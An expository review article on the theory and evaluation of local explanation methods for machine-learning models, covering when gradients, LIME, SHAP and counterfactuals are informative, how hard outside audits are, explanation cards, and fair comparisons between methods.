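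The gradient becomes informative when there is a limit on how fast the model's slopes change. Limiting only how steep the model can be does not help, because the function can still change direction inside the tiny ball. Suppose a model of one feature outputs 0.5 at $x_0$, its slope stays between -2 and 2, and the slope changes by at most 2 per unit. At $x_0 + 0.1$, the output could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. Once the reader knows that the slope at $x_0$ is 1, the range shrinks to between 0.59 and 0.61. The limit on how fast the slope changes is the same kind of assumption that made a list of slopes an accurate description of the model on a ball.

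A model can be simple overall and still have uninformative gradients. Günther and colleagues consider functions that stay within a small distance of a straight line but may wiggle. If we add $0.001\sin(10^6 x)$ to a line with slope 0.5, the graph looks the same, but the slope at a given point can be anything from −999.5 to 1,000.5.

They treat LIME as an approximation to the gradient and expect many of their results to carry over to explanations that smooth the gradient over a small neighbourhood. These results need not hold for LIME when it samples widely. If we fit a line to the wiggly model by least squares, using points drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the fitted slope is within 0.008 of the true one, which tells the reader a great deal about the model everywhere.

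### SHAP values of deep trees

Günther and colleagues prove that interventional SHAP values are uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree, with no limit on its depth. This holds even though SHAP, unlike a gradient, takes account of the model's outputs far from $x_0$.

Their proof relies on masked inputs keeping some of the applicant's values. Apart from the average output, the SHAP values at $x_0$ depend only on the model's outputs at inputs that share at least one exact feature value with $x_0$. If every feature varies continuously, a randomly sampled input almost never does. A deep enough tree can therefore enclose each sampled input in a box small enough to avoid every feature value of $x_0$, and assign that box an output that fits the label. These boxes change the average output slightly, but changing the tree's outputs elsewhere can offset this. The resulting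 tree fits every label and leaves the SHAP values at $x_0$ unchanged.

This theorem's statement omits an exception. If outputs can't exceed 1 and the model outputs 1 everywhere, a reader can infer from the SHAP values that the average output is 1. Only a function that outputs 1 almost everywhere has that average, so the explanation determines the model. The theorem also requires continuous features. If one feature is a yes/no answer, many sampled inputs share it with $x_0$, and changing the outputs around them can change the SHAP values.

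The result holds even for additive models, which SHAP is supposed to explain best. An additive model sums a separate function of each feature, so the SHAP value of income is exactly the contribution of the applicant's income minus the average contribution of income. But if the function for income can be a tree of any depth, a reader who knows what an income of 30,000 contributes can infer nothing about what 30,001 contributes.

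SHAP becomes informative again when the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth. A tree of depth 6 has at most 64 leaves. Some samples take all of a tree's leaves to fit, so none is free to bring the average output back to the value that the SHAP values require. So for large enough $n$, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ can't fit some labellings that $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ can.

### When the data lie on a diagonal

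SHAP can also be uninformative about simple models if real inputs fill only part of the input space. In an example that Günther and colleagues give, two features always have the same value, so the data lie on the diagonal of a square. The model is constant on each cell of a known grid and its average output over the data is zero. (Without this last condition, the sum of the SHAP values would tell the reader the average.)

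With a grid of two cells per side, each feature is either low or high, and real inputs are (low, low) or (high, high). Working through the Shapley formula for an input in the (high, high) cell gives

$$\phi_1 = \frac{f(x_0)}{2} + \frac{f(\text{high, low}) - f(\text{low, high})}{4}.$$

If the prediction is 0.5, the attributions are (0.25, 0.25) when the model gives the same output on the two hybrids, (high, low) and (low, high). If it outputs 1 on (high, low) and −1 on (low, high), the attributions are (0.75, −0.25), and swapping those outputs gives (−0.25, 0.75). All three models agree on every input that can occur. With a finer grid, there is more to learn about the model's behavior on the diagonal, but the SHAP values still don't help, because whatever the model does there, suitable outputs off the diagonal can produce the same attributions.

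### Is this the right test?

Günther and colleagues go too far in concluding that, unless the developer vouches for a simple model or a stable explanation, "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from current local explanations. Suppose an applicant scores 0.2 and the SHAP values sum to −0.4, so the average score is 0.6. If scores lie between 0 and 1, at least half of all applicants must score 0.2 or more, since otherwise the average would be below 0.6. This holds for any model, including trees of unlimited depth. Rademacher complexity doesn't reflect this, because a function with an average of 0.6 can still fit any finite sample of labels.

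Most statistical evidence counts as uninformative under this measure for the same reason. Günther and colleagues prove that a rule such as "99% of applicants with an income above 50,000 and debts below 5,000 get the same decision" is uninformative about trees of unlimited depth, although a rule with no exceptions is informative. Even a million exact outputs of the model would be uninformative, since a deep tree can agree with all of them and still fit any labels on new inputs. Yet a few hundred random queries can show with high confidence that a surrogate is rarely wrong. An "uninformative" explanation therefore rules out no pattern of behaviour on a finite sample of other inputs, but the reader may still learn something from it.

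The definition counts any decrease in complexity as informative, however small. Suppose the slope of a one-feature model stays between −1 and 1 but can change by a million per unit. Learning that the slope at $x_0$ is zero lowers the highest possible output at any other point by at most half a millionth. The gradient therefore counts as informative even though it is useless in practice. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they establish only whether an explanation gives any information, and name measuring the amount as the next step.

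Whether an explanation is informative also depends as much on what the reader knows as on the model. The SHAP values of a tree of depth 6 are informative to someone who knows that the depth is at most 6, but not to someone who knows only that the model is a tree. The paper's title, which says that informative explanations exist only for simple functions, is therefore a little misleading, because a simple function isn't enough if the reader cannot know that it is simple.

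One could also object that an applicant wants an account of one decision, not a way to reconstruct the model. Günther and colleagues reply that LIME, SHAP and similar methods all evaluate the model at inputs other than $x_0$, so their explanations should reflect its behavior there, and that judging each explanation in isolation may be impossible. The reply is reasonable for anyone who wants to act on an explanation, such as an applicant who plans to reapply with a higher income and needs to know the model's output for that new input.

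### Would a higher income help?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies what an explanation lets its reader infer about a model. Suppose a lender's score depends only on income, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the applicant's income is 0.5. The first model's score is 0 up to an income of 0.2, climbs to 0.4 at an income of 0.4 and to 0.6 at 0.6, then falls back to 0 at 0.8. The second model mirrors the first, so its score at income $t$ is the first model's score at $1-t$.

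Both models give the applicant a score of 0.5 and have an average score of 0.2, so SHAP attributes 0.3 to income in both. A small raise increases the applicant's score in the first model and lowers it in the second.

Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model behaves in one way when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its current value, for instance that the score rises with income. The alternative is a different behaviour, such as a falling score. A test reads the attribution and decides between them, possibly with the help of a coin toss. Its specificity is the probability that it correctly accepts the null hypothesis, taken for the model on which it does worst. Its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly accepts the alternative, again for the worst model. They prove that

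$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

A test that tosses a fair coin scores 1/2 on each, so no test based on the attribution does better than guessing.

The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. First, the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Second, when the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Interventional SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a baseline to the input. LIME lacks the first property, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

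The proof generalises the mirror-image example. For a model that depends on a single feature, the two properties together make the attribution equal the output at $x_0$ minus the average output. We can fix the model's behaviour near $x_0$ however we like, then adjust it outside that neighbourhood until the average output gives any attribution we want. This requires some baseline data outside the neighbourhood and a model class that includes piecewise linear functions, which neural networks of moderate size can represent.

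This is a worst-case result, so SHAP may still do better than a coin toss on the models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues try to extend the result to typical models by considering models of the form $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that if the baseline average of $x^n$ is between 1/2 and 1, the attribution at $x = 1$ has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time.

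The proof leaves out the baseline average of $x$. The statement still holds if that average is zero or negative, but can fail if it is positive. With $n = 2$ and a baseline that is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, the signs disagree for 31% of models. If the baseline is always 0.8, they disagree for 2%. SHAP values are a much better guide to small changes when the baseline is close to the input.

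Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of moving a feature by up to 10% of its range. One task was to predict whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output more, and the other was to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on the images. Their version of LIME samples from a narrow normal distribution around the input, unlike the public LIME software for tabular data.

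People use SHAP to predict the effect of small changes, although one could argue that it compares an applicant with the average and was never meant for this. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

They also state that gradients, unlike SHAP, can always show whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the neighbourhood is small enough. This is wrong as stated, and it seems to contradict the result that gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions. However small the neighbourhood, a steep enough parabola with its lowest point at $x_0$ changes a lot within it, yet its slope at $x_0$ is zero, like that of a constant function. The proof lets the size of the neighbourhood depend on the model. A single size works for all models only if there is a limit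 on how fast slopes change, which is the condition that Günther and colleagues found. The contrast with SHAP still holds under that condition, because rounding off the corners of the two mirror-image models does not change the argument.

### Asking the model directly

Someone who can query the model doesn't need to infer its behaviour from an attribution. Suppose the output never changes faster than the inputs ($L = 1$) and an auditor wants to know whether raising income by up to 0.05 could change the score by 0.01 or more. The auditor can settle this with three queries, by dividing the range into three equal parts and querying the middle of each. Every income in the range is then within 0.0084 of a query, so a change of 0.01 anywhere would show up as a change of at least 0.0016 at one of the three. By comparison, Bilodeau and colleagues estimated SHAP values from 500 masks and 100 baseline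 rows in their experiments on tabular data.

The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, the same grid has $3^{10}$, or 59,049, points. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 random queries would detect a change 90% of the time. That is correct for a change in the middle of the region, but one only in a corner can take up a thousandth as much space. The grid finds both changes, while random sampling would need about 22 million queries to find the one in the corner.

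These guarantees depend on knowing $L$, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that the same knowledge doesn't give SHAP similar guarantees. They recommend deciding on the question first and then querying the model about it, which is sound advice for a developer or an auditor with access to the model, but applicants usually don't have that access.

### Checking explanations from the outside

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) describes a hypothetical consumer group that collects the records of $n$ random applicants, with the decision and explanation each received. The group wants to know whether the explanations match the model, but it can't submit its own inputs.

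In this framework, an explanation consists of a region around the applicant and a simple rule that is supposed to reproduce the model's yes/no decisions there, such as "everyone in this region is refused". An explanation is bad if its rule is wrong for more than a share $\gamma$ of the people in its region. The auditor has to estimate the share of explanations that are bad.

The group may not have enough applicants in the same region to estimate the share of bad explanations. Suppose it has only one applicant per region and finds that the rule is wrong for 20% of them. Perhaps every rule is wrong for 20% of the people it covers, or a fifth of the rules are wrong for everyone and the rest are perfect. If $\gamma$ is 25%, the share of bad explanations is zero in the first case and 20% in the second, and the group can't tell which case it is in. Two applicants per region would help distinguish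 these cases, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct harder ones that look identical until some region contains many applicants.

Let $\lambda$ be the share of the population in the smallest region, and let $\epsilon$ be the larger of two error tolerances, one for the estimated share and one for the threshold $\gamma$. They prove that for any auditing method there are a model and a set of explanations on which it fails with probability at least 1/3 if

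$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\epsilon}}.$$

The constants in the proof are $c_0 = 1/2592$ and $c_1 = 8$. For the credit model with ten evenly spread features, a ball of radius 0.1 contains about one applicant in ten million. With tolerances of 0.01, the auditor can fail even with 100,000 applicants. With 20 features and the same radius, the bound rises to 280 billion applicants, far more than the number of people alive. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give an auditing method whose data requirement grows in proportion to $1/\lambda$, so the amount of data an audit needs does depend mainly on the size of the regions.

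A developer can't always avoid small regions. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres of nearly equal size, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other on the innermost and outermost spheres. Any linear rule for a point on the outermost sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most a fraction $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. For 100 features, that fraction is about $6 \times 10^{-48}$.

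Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out that the bound doesn't apply to SHAP, because a list of SHAP values comes with neither a region nor a rule. This is hardly an advantage, since an outsider then has no claim about other applicants to check. Small regions are much less of a problem for auditors who can choose their own queries, because they can generate as many inputs inside a region as they need, however few real applicants it contains. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that trustworthy audits will require a third party with more access to the model.

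### Explanation cards

Explanations that cover a region repeatedly do better than explanations of a single point. Building on this, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) make a practical proposal in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*: providers would issue each explanation with a card that describes where the explanation holds and which conclusions the reader may draw from it.

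Their first card is for a loan applicant and uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. The system has refused the loan because the applicant has no savings, and suggests opening a savings account and saving 100 Deutschmarks. Such advice is a counterfactual explanation, an input close to the applicant's that would get the opposite decision. By itself, it is uninformative about continuous models, because the decision could flip back at 101 marks. The card adds that the advice remains valid for any larger amount, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that a change in job or number of dependants could alter the decision. It also says that similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 marks saved, would get the same refusal and the same advice.

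The provider can get all this from the tree, since each leaf covers a box of inputs with the same decision. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative about any continuous model if it comes with a box of any size in which it holds. The card gives the box's size, so the applicant can judge whether the guarantee is useful.

For SHAP, they define local stability. The SHAP values at $x_0$ are locally stable on a region $U$, with tolerances $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_d$, if

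$$|\phi_j(x) - \phi_j(x_0)| \le \varepsilon_j \quad\text{for every } x \text{ in } U \text{ and every feature } j.$$

Suppose outputs lie between 0 and 1 and some of the data fall in $U$. Then, by the theorem, stable SHAP values are informative about trees of any depth, and about all continuous functions, if the tolerances sum to less than $f(x_0)$ or less than $1 - f(x_0)$. One of these bounds is always at least 1/2, so a sum below 1/2 is enough.

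SHAP values add up to the prediction minus a fixed average, so if each value moves by at most its tolerance $\varepsilon_j$, the prediction moves by at most the sum of the tolerances. For an applicant with a score of 0.2 and ten features, each with a tolerance of 0.02, every applicant in $U$ must score between 0 and 0.4. Without the guarantee, a deep tree could give sampled inputs in $U$ a score of 1.

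The proof uses only the limit on how far the prediction moves, not the SHAP values. A provider who wrote "everyone in this region scores between 0 and 0.4" without giving attributions would also give the reader an informative explanation. The theorem therefore supports disclosing regions where the prediction is stable more than it supports using SHAP.

A second result shows that if each feature's SHAP value depends almost entirely on that feature within a region, an additive model approximates $f$ there. With $d$ features, if the other features account for a variance of at most $\varepsilon$ in each SHAP value, the additive model's mean squared error is at most $d^2\varepsilon$. For ten features and a variance of 0.0001, the root mean squared error is at most 0.1. This guarantees fidelity on a stated region, which SHAP values alone do not.

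The SHAP card is for a doctor who wants to understand why a model classifies a patient as having heart disease. It gives the patient's score, 0.565, where any positive score means "sick", and a region that contains the 50 most similar patients. The region is limited to men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure between 112 and 160, and it also has limits on cholesterol, heart rate and other features. For each feature, the card plots the SHAP values of these patients. It also shows a band between the smallest and largest change in the prediction across the 50 patients when that feature alone varies.

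If the band is narrow, the doctor can read the plot as the approximate effect of age on the prediction, but if it is wide, the card carries a warning against this reading. In one of the paper's examples, the SHAP value for age rises with age across similar patients, but the model's prediction for the patient falls as age increases. This can happen because the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also depend on age and may fall by more than the SHAP value for age rises.

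The heart disease card gives weaker assurance than the loan card because it is based on checks of only 50 patients, not every point in the region. It also explains a raw score that isn't limited to the range from 0 to 1, so the stability theorem doesn't apply directly. For tree models, a provider could give a stronger guarantee, because interventional SHAP values stay exactly the same until a feature crosses a threshold used by one of the trees. The thresholds closest to the patient therefore define a box within which the values don't change, though in a large forest this box may be tiny.

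Outsiders can also test some of a card's claims, though the audit bound applies to these tests. "Everyone in this box is refused" is the kind of explanation that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use in their proof. If 5% of applicants fit the description on the loan card, a group that pools 1,000 decisions will have about 50 to compare. If only one in ten million fits, the group will almost certainly have none and will have to trust the provider.

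### What the EU AI Act might require

In their 2025 paper, Günther and colleagues found it hard to imagine that local explanations in their current form could satisfy the EU's AI Act. Article 13, the transparency rule that Rao discusses, requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers, such as hospitals and banks, instructions for use that cover the system's capabilities and limitations. The 2026 paper argues that cards could help meet this requirement because they explain individual outputs and also state the limits of those explanations.

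Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer must provide this explanation and could use the provider's card as a starting point. Rao's regulatory claim bears on neither this duty nor Article 13. According to Günther and colleagues, a 2026 amendment applies the high-risk requirements to stand-alone systems from December 2027 and to systems built into regulated products from August 2028.

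They present this as a possible route to compliance, and much will depend on technical standards that European bodies are still writing. They leave it to future studies to test whether applicants and doctors who receive a card draw fewer wrong conclusions.

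## Comparing explanation methods on equal terms

A provider that wants to issue explanations first has to choose a method. Published tests differ on whether LIME or SHAP is better, largely because they score the two against different targets. A useful first step is to take a single model and list what each method requires and provides.

### Five ways to explain one forest

Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 1 by averaging 1,000 decision trees. Each tree has depth 6 and 64 leaves, and each applicant is described by 20 features. To explain a refusal, the lender could use LIME, KernelSHAP or TreeSHAP. It could also train one tree of depth 6 to imitate the forest for all applicants (a global surrogate), or let people query the forest directly.

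In the table, each sampling method gets 5,000 queries, KernelSHAP uses a single baseline, and every stored number takes 32 bits. The reader already has the applicant's record and the baseline.

| Method | Reader receives | Stand-alone bits | Model-relative bits | Queries | Computing steps | Proven guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20 weights and an intercept | 672 | at most LIME's code and a seed | 5,000 | 30 million | estimation: weights approach an explicit limit as samples grow |
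| KernelSHAP | 20 attributions and a starting value | 672 | at most KernelSHAP's code and a seed | 5,000 | 30 million | estimation: attributions approach the Shapley values as samples grow |
| TreeSHAP | 20 attributions and a starting value | 672 | up to 672 | none, but it reads the trees | 2.3 million | estimation: exact, under its own rule for missing features |
| Surrogate tree | one tree with 64 leaves | 4,400 | at most the training code, a seed and the training records | 5,000, once for all applicants | 30 million, plus training | fidelity: on average, after a test on fresh random applicants |
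| Call the model | one line of code | up to 4.4 million | a few dozen | one per use | 6,000 per use | fidelity: exact on every input |

A tree of depth 6 has 63 splits, each of which takes 5 bits to name a feature and 32 bits for a threshold. Including its 64 leaf values, the tree takes about 4,400 bits to describe. The forest's description is 1,000 times as long. Each query passes an input through 6,000 splits, so 5,000 queries take 30 million steps.

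The methods barely differ in the model-relative column, except for TreeSHAP. A reader who can query the forest can rerun LIME with the same random seed and get the same list, although with only 20 features, writing out the 672 bits may be shorter than LIME's code. Querying the forest is not enough to recover its TreeSHAP values, since two trees that both computed AND correctly got different TreeSHAP attributions, so a reader without the trees needs the list.

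The three attribution methods have only estimation guarantees, which don't limit how far their surrogates' predictions can be from the forest's. Training doesn't give the surrogate tree a fidelity guarantee either, but the lender can get one by testing the tree. Suppose the lender sets aside 1,000 of the 5,000 queries to test the tree on randomly chosen applicants not used in training, and the tree's average error on them is 0.03. By Hoeffding's inequality, the lender can be 95% confident that the average error over all applicants is below 0.07. Because the guarantee comes from the test, the same approach works for a LIME or SHAP surrogate tested on fresh masks.

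The table omits the other two kinds of guarantee because neither is available for this forest. No existence theorem shows that some tree of depth 6 approximates it closely, and the grid bound for smooth models doesn't apply because a forest's output jumps. Günther and colleagues' inference result for SHAP concerns single trees of known depth.

### An unfair comparison and a fair one

LIME's list is less than a sixth as long as the surrogate tree, but it covers only one applicant, while the tree covers all of them. For 10,000 applicants, LIME's lists take 6.7 million bits, more than the forest itself, and the tree still takes 4,400 bits.

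Rao contrasts local and global explanations by comparing lengths from different columns. By that method, the instruction "if the applicant is within 0.1 of this one, call the forest", which takes under 800 bits, looks more than 5,000 times simpler than a stand-alone copy of the forest. Removing the condition would make the instruction even shorter, even though it would then cover every applicant.

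For a fair comparison, we return to AND at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline. LIME and KernelSHAP query the same four masks, and each returns two weights and an intercept. LIME's kernel again halves a mask's weight for each feature the mask replaces. If we average the squared errors using LIME's kernel weights, LIME's surrogate has a lower error (0.049) than SHAP's (0.111).

If the reader wants to account for the whole difference in the model's output between the applicant and the baseline, the surrogate has to be exact at both points. SHAP's surrogate meets this requirement, unlike LIME's. If the reader cares about the largest error on any mask, the equal-weight surrogate is better than both SHAP's and LIME's.

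A comparison therefore has to hold five things fixed: what the method and the reader can access, which inputs the explanation should cover, how to measure error, how many queries each method gets, and what the reader wants to know. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly proposes that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that they share a baseline, a value function and a way of perturbing the input. It recommends checking first that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing baselines and value functions, and then ruling out sampling error with a larger query budget. A disagreement is worth reporting only if it remains after these checks.

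Query budgets are easy to get wrong because "samples" can mean different things. LIME with 5,000 samples makes 5,000 queries, but KernelSHAP with 5,000 masks and 100 baseline rows makes 500,000. With a budget of 5,000 queries, KernelSHAP could evaluate only 50 masks.

Comparing a local explanation with a global one requires a test that both can take. Nagarajan and Li define a suitable one, which they call mirrored neighbourhood fidelity:

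$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[(g_{x'}(x) - f(x))^2\bigr].$$

The test measures how well $g_{x'}$, the explanation made for a point $x'$ near a real applicant $x$, predicts the model's output for $x$. A global surrogate uses the same $g$ for everyone, so its score is its average squared error. SHAP can't be scored this way because its surrogate gives no prediction for other applicants.

Nagarajan and Li also prove a fidelity guarantee for methods that fit all their local explanations to one shared dataset. If the explanations fit that dataset well and their neighbourhoods overlap enough, they will also fit unseen applicants. The guarantee doesn't cover LIME, because LIME draws new samples for each explanation.

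### Why no method wins everywhere

The AND example is a small case of a general pattern. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, write eight explanation methods as solutions to the same problem:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{Z}}\;\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi).$$

The method perturbs the input $x_0$ at random and picks the function $g$ with the smallest average loss $\ell$ from a simple class $\mathcal{G}$. The neighbourhood is the distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ of the perturbations $\xi$. In these terms, LIME and KernelSHAP differ only in how they weight the masks. C-LIME, a variant of LIME, adds normally distributed noise to $x_0$ instead of masking it. SmoothGrad adds the same noise but matches the model's slopes rather than its outputs. Integrated Gradients also matches slopes, but it scales the whole input by a random factor between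 0 and 1.

Their "no free lunch" theorem uses the smallest worst-case loss that any function in the class can achieve over all inputs:

$$d(f,\mathcal{G}) = \min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\,\max_{x}\,\ell(f,g,0,x).$$

According to the theorem, if an explanation has a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ throughout one neighbourhood, its largest loss in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$. When linear functions approximate AND and loss is measured by absolute error, $d$ is 1/4, and each of the three surrogates is off by at least 1/4 on some mask.

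The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of $d$. No function in the class has a largest loss below $d$, so the explanation must have a loss of at least $d$ at some input, and any neighbourhood containing that input satisfies the theorem. That input may be far from the applicant. The theorem also doesn't prove that different methods perform best in different neighbourhoods, because it would hold for a method that returned LIME's surrogate plus 100, which would perform worse than LIME everywhere.

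The experiments are better evidence for that claim. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a neural network that estimates life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They altered the features each method ranked least important, which should hardly change the output if the ranking is good. When they set these features to zero, the best methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and two others. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. A benchmark designer can therefore decide the winner by choosing how to perturb the input.

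Han and colleagues propose selecting a method by a rule they call model recovery. If the model belongs to the simple class, some choice of perturbations must make the method return the model exactly. For a linear model with continuous features, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the coefficients, while LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the first group for continuous features and mask-based methods for yes/no features. They find none of the eight methods suitable for features with several discrete values.

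The rule favours one of the questions a reader might have. If a feature has a coefficient of 0.4 and a value of 0.5, a gradient gives it 0.4, which is how fast the score changes with the feature. SHAP with a zero baseline gives it 0.2, which is how much the feature added to the score. A reader who wants to know how much the feature added has no reason to prefer gradients.

The other argument against masks is stronger. If a model outputs $\sin(2\pi x)$ and the applicant has $x = 1$, the output is 0, the same as at a baseline of $x = 0$. Every mask gives the same output, so no mask-based method can detect that the output is changing rapidly at $x = 1$.

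### What LIME's weights converge to

A fair test of LIME also has to take account of what its weights estimate. *Explaining the Explainer* works this out for a linear model $f(x) = a_1x_1 + \dots + a_dx_d + b$. The samples follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and each has the weight $\exp(-\|x - x_0\|^2/2\nu^2)$, where $\nu$ is the bandwidth. As the number of samples grows, the weight of feature $j$ approaches a limit that we can write as

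$$\beta_j = a_j\,(m_j^{\text{in}} - m_j^{\text{out}}).$$

Here $m_j^{\text{in}}$ is the weighted average of feature $j$ over samples in the applicant's bin, and $m_j^{\text{out}}$ is the same average over all other samples. Features the model does not use have $a_j = 0$ and correctly get a weight of zero.

The other weights are harder to interpret. One experiment used the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, which ignored eight other features. With a bandwidth of 1, the limiting weights of the first two features were 11.4 and −4.1, although the model is equally sensitive to both. With a bandwidth of 0.53, the weight of the second feature fell to zero.

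A feature's weight vanishes when its averages inside and outside the bin are equal. If $c_j$ is the midpoint of the bin, this happens at

$$\nu^2 = \sigma^2\,\frac{x_{0,j} - c_j}{c_j - \mu_j},$$

provided that the right side is positive. Take a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an applicant with a value of 0.5. The applicant's bin runs from 0 to 0.674, and the critical bandwidth is about 0.69. With a very wide bandwidth, LIME's weight is $0.43a_j$, and with a bandwidth of 0.5 it is $-0.11a_j$.

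A reader who takes the weight as a slope can therefore get even the sign wrong. The applicant is near the top of the bin, so with a narrow bandwidth, the samples outside the bin that count most tend to lie above it. Being in the bin means having a lower value than those samples, so the negative weight is correct as a comparison between the bin and its surroundings.

The public LIME software weights samples only by which bins they share with the instance being explained, so the bandwidth cancels out of the limit for a linear model. The weight LIME gives a feature is then the model's coefficient times the gap between the average of the instance's bin and the average of the other three bins. Garreau and von Luxburg confirm that these weights are proportional to the model's coefficients. A feature's weight can still be zero, however much the feature matters to the model. If the average income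 in the four bins is 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 90,000, the first, second and fourth bins average 40,000, the same as the third, so an applicant in the third bin gets a weight of zero for income.

Garreau and von Luxburg find artifacts that can make LIME's explanations misleading for models that divide the input space into boxes, such as trees and forests. For images, LIME uses patches instead of bins, which again changes what its weights estimate. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that for smooth models, these weights resemble the pixels' Integrated Gradients summed over each patch. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives separate limits for text and shows that they are linear in the model, so the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations.

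### A model with known importances

Some models are simple enough that we can read each feature's importance directly from them and compare explanations against it. In their September 2026 audit, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues trained such a "glass-box" model on a US health survey with 442,067 respondents to identify people who had had a heart attack. The model, an explainable boosting machine, adds up a learned curve for each feature and a learned surface for some pairs of features.

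Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared the model's own ranking of features with rankings from KernelSHAP and LIME using Kendall's τ, which is the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. KernelSHAP's τ rose from 0.724 with 25 samples to 0.870 with 500, so the share of pairs in the right order rose from 86% to 93.5%. LIME's τ stayed at about 0.63, or 81% of pairs in the right order. The overlap between LIME's top ten features and the true top ten was 0.45 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list. This means LIME got about six of the ten right, although Bin Tareaf and colleagues say it got roughly half wrong.

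The reference is close to the quantity that SHAP estimates. When a model only adds up single-feature curves, each feature's SHAP value is its curve's contribution minus that curve's average. The usual software for these models ranks features by the average size of these same values. The match is less clear for the surfaces for pairs of features, because SHAP splits each pair's contribution between its two features and the paper doesn't explain how its reference handles pairs. Even exact SHAP values might therefore not reach a τ of 1, but the test still favours SHAP.

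LIME's weights compare one bin with the others, so they need not produce this ranking, no matter how many samples LIME draws. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that LIME "never converged at any budget", but we would also see a flat line at 0.63 if LIME had converged to a different quantity.

The rise in KernelSHAP's score probably doesn't show how many queries it needs either. The same test used up to 10,000 samples for TreeSHAP, which doesn't sample masks, so "samples" seems to mean the number of respondents whose explanations are averaged. A ranking based on 25 people would be noisy even if each explanation were exact.

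TreeSHAP levelled off at 0.884, but it explained a different model, a set of boosted trees trained on the same data, so some of the shortfall may be a real difference between the two models. The audit does support the conclusion that KernelSHAP recovers the average contributions in a nearly additive model better than LIME does.

### Other tests with known answers

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) point out in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* that "ground truth" can mean either what determines the outcome in the data or what determines the model's prediction. An explanation of a model should be judged against what determines the model's prediction.

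In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) generated 10,000 credit scores from a linear formula with four features, trained five kinds of model on them and computed SHAP values for each model. By the formula, the average size of the SHAP values should be 31.25 for length of credit history and 25 for credit utilization. The averages were 29.6 and 24 for a random forest, and 35.4 and 22.6 for a convolutional network. Li treats this as a weakness of explanations, since one can't tell from the data alone which explanation is right. But the five models are different functions, so each set of SHAP values could be accurate for its own model.

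*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) also uses a formula that generated the data as the reference. Katakam trained neural networks on three synthetic tasks with 20 features, most of them pure noise, and ranked the features for each prediction. The table gives the average rank correlation with the reference, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.696 | 0.642 |
| Nonlinear, few features | 0.358 | 0.511 |
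| Interactions between features | 0.230 | 0.466 |

The reference multiplies the formula's slope by the feature's distance from its average, which is not what SHAP estimates. For a term $x^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the reference at $x = 1$ is 2, but the SHAP value is $1 - 1 = 0$. SHAP's lead on the nonlinear tasks therefore doesn't come from a reference chosen to suit it. Katakam's own method, which had the highest rank correlation on all three tasks, multiplies slopes by distances from the average, as the reference does. SHAP and LIME also had different access to the network, since this version of SHAP reads the network's internals, while LIME had only 1,000 samples per prediction.

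Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the true importance of an input component as the drop in the model's output when that component alone is removed. They tested nine methods against this standard and found significant limitations. However, for OR at (1, 1), removing either feature alone leaves the output unchanged, so the "true" importances are (0, 0), and the exact Shapley values, (1/2, 1/2), would count as errors.

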